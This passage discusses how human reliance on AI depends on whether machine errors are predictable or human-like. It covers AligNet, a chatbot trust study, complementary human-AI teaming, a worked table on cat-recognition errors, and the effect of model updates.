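One way to improve reliance would be to make machines fail where people expect them to. People predict a machine's abilities much as they would a person's (the human generalization function), so a machine would surprise them less if it had difficulty with the same tasks as people. Training methods such as AligNet can bring at least some of a network's judgements closer to people's. In the framework of Zahedi, Sreedharan and colleagues, trust usually grows as people come to believe that a machine's model of the task resembles their own.

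A friendly manner can make a chatbot seem more human and raise trust without making its errors rarer or easier to predict. In *Generative Confidants*, Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine (2026) studied 24 people who regularly used chatbots for emotional support. The chatbots' personal, positive language seemed to build trust, but also to discourage users from remembering that they were talking to a machine. The study was small and covered an unusual use of chatbots.

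The opposing view is that a machine is useful because it differs from people. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming*, a review of 133 studies, describe the aim of such teams as combining complementary strengths, such as a machine's fast computation and a person's understanding of context. As in the earlier example with cat pictures, different mistakes help only if the owner can find out which answer is right. Knowing where the machine fails is one way to do this. Suppose again that the owner and the machine each recognise the cat in 90 of 100 pictures, and that the owner fails on the ten blurry ones:

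| Where the machine fails | What the owner can do | Correct together |
|---|---|---|
| On the same ten blurry pictures | Nothing, since they never disagree | 90 |
| On ten other pictures, with no pattern | Toss a coin when they disagree | 90 on average |
| On ten sharp pictures taken at night, as the owner knows | Follow the machine except at night | 100 |

The third machine is no more accurate or human-like than the second, but its errors are predictable. This table assumes that the owner looks at every picture, as when using the machine for a second opinion. Human-likeness is worth more when the owner hands over a job and does not check it. If the first machine watches the room alone, the owner can guess that its reports will be unreliable when the picture is blurry, and look in person. The machine adds no new ability, but it saves the owner work without making unexpected errors.

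People can evidently use tools whose errors are unlike human errors, as they do with calculators. Dividing work between people and AI according to their strengths would take advantage of this difference. In the 2026 analysis, teams did better in experiments that gave people and AI different parts of a task, but this is a correlation, and those experiments may have differed in other ways too.

Frequent updates are a reason to prefer a machine whose errors resemble people's. Users have to learn an unfamiliar pattern of errors by experience, and may have to learn a new one with the next version, but they can guess without experience that blurry pictures are hard. Compatible updates would offer some of the same stability without requiring the machine to fail where people do, but only to users who had time to learn the earlier pattern.
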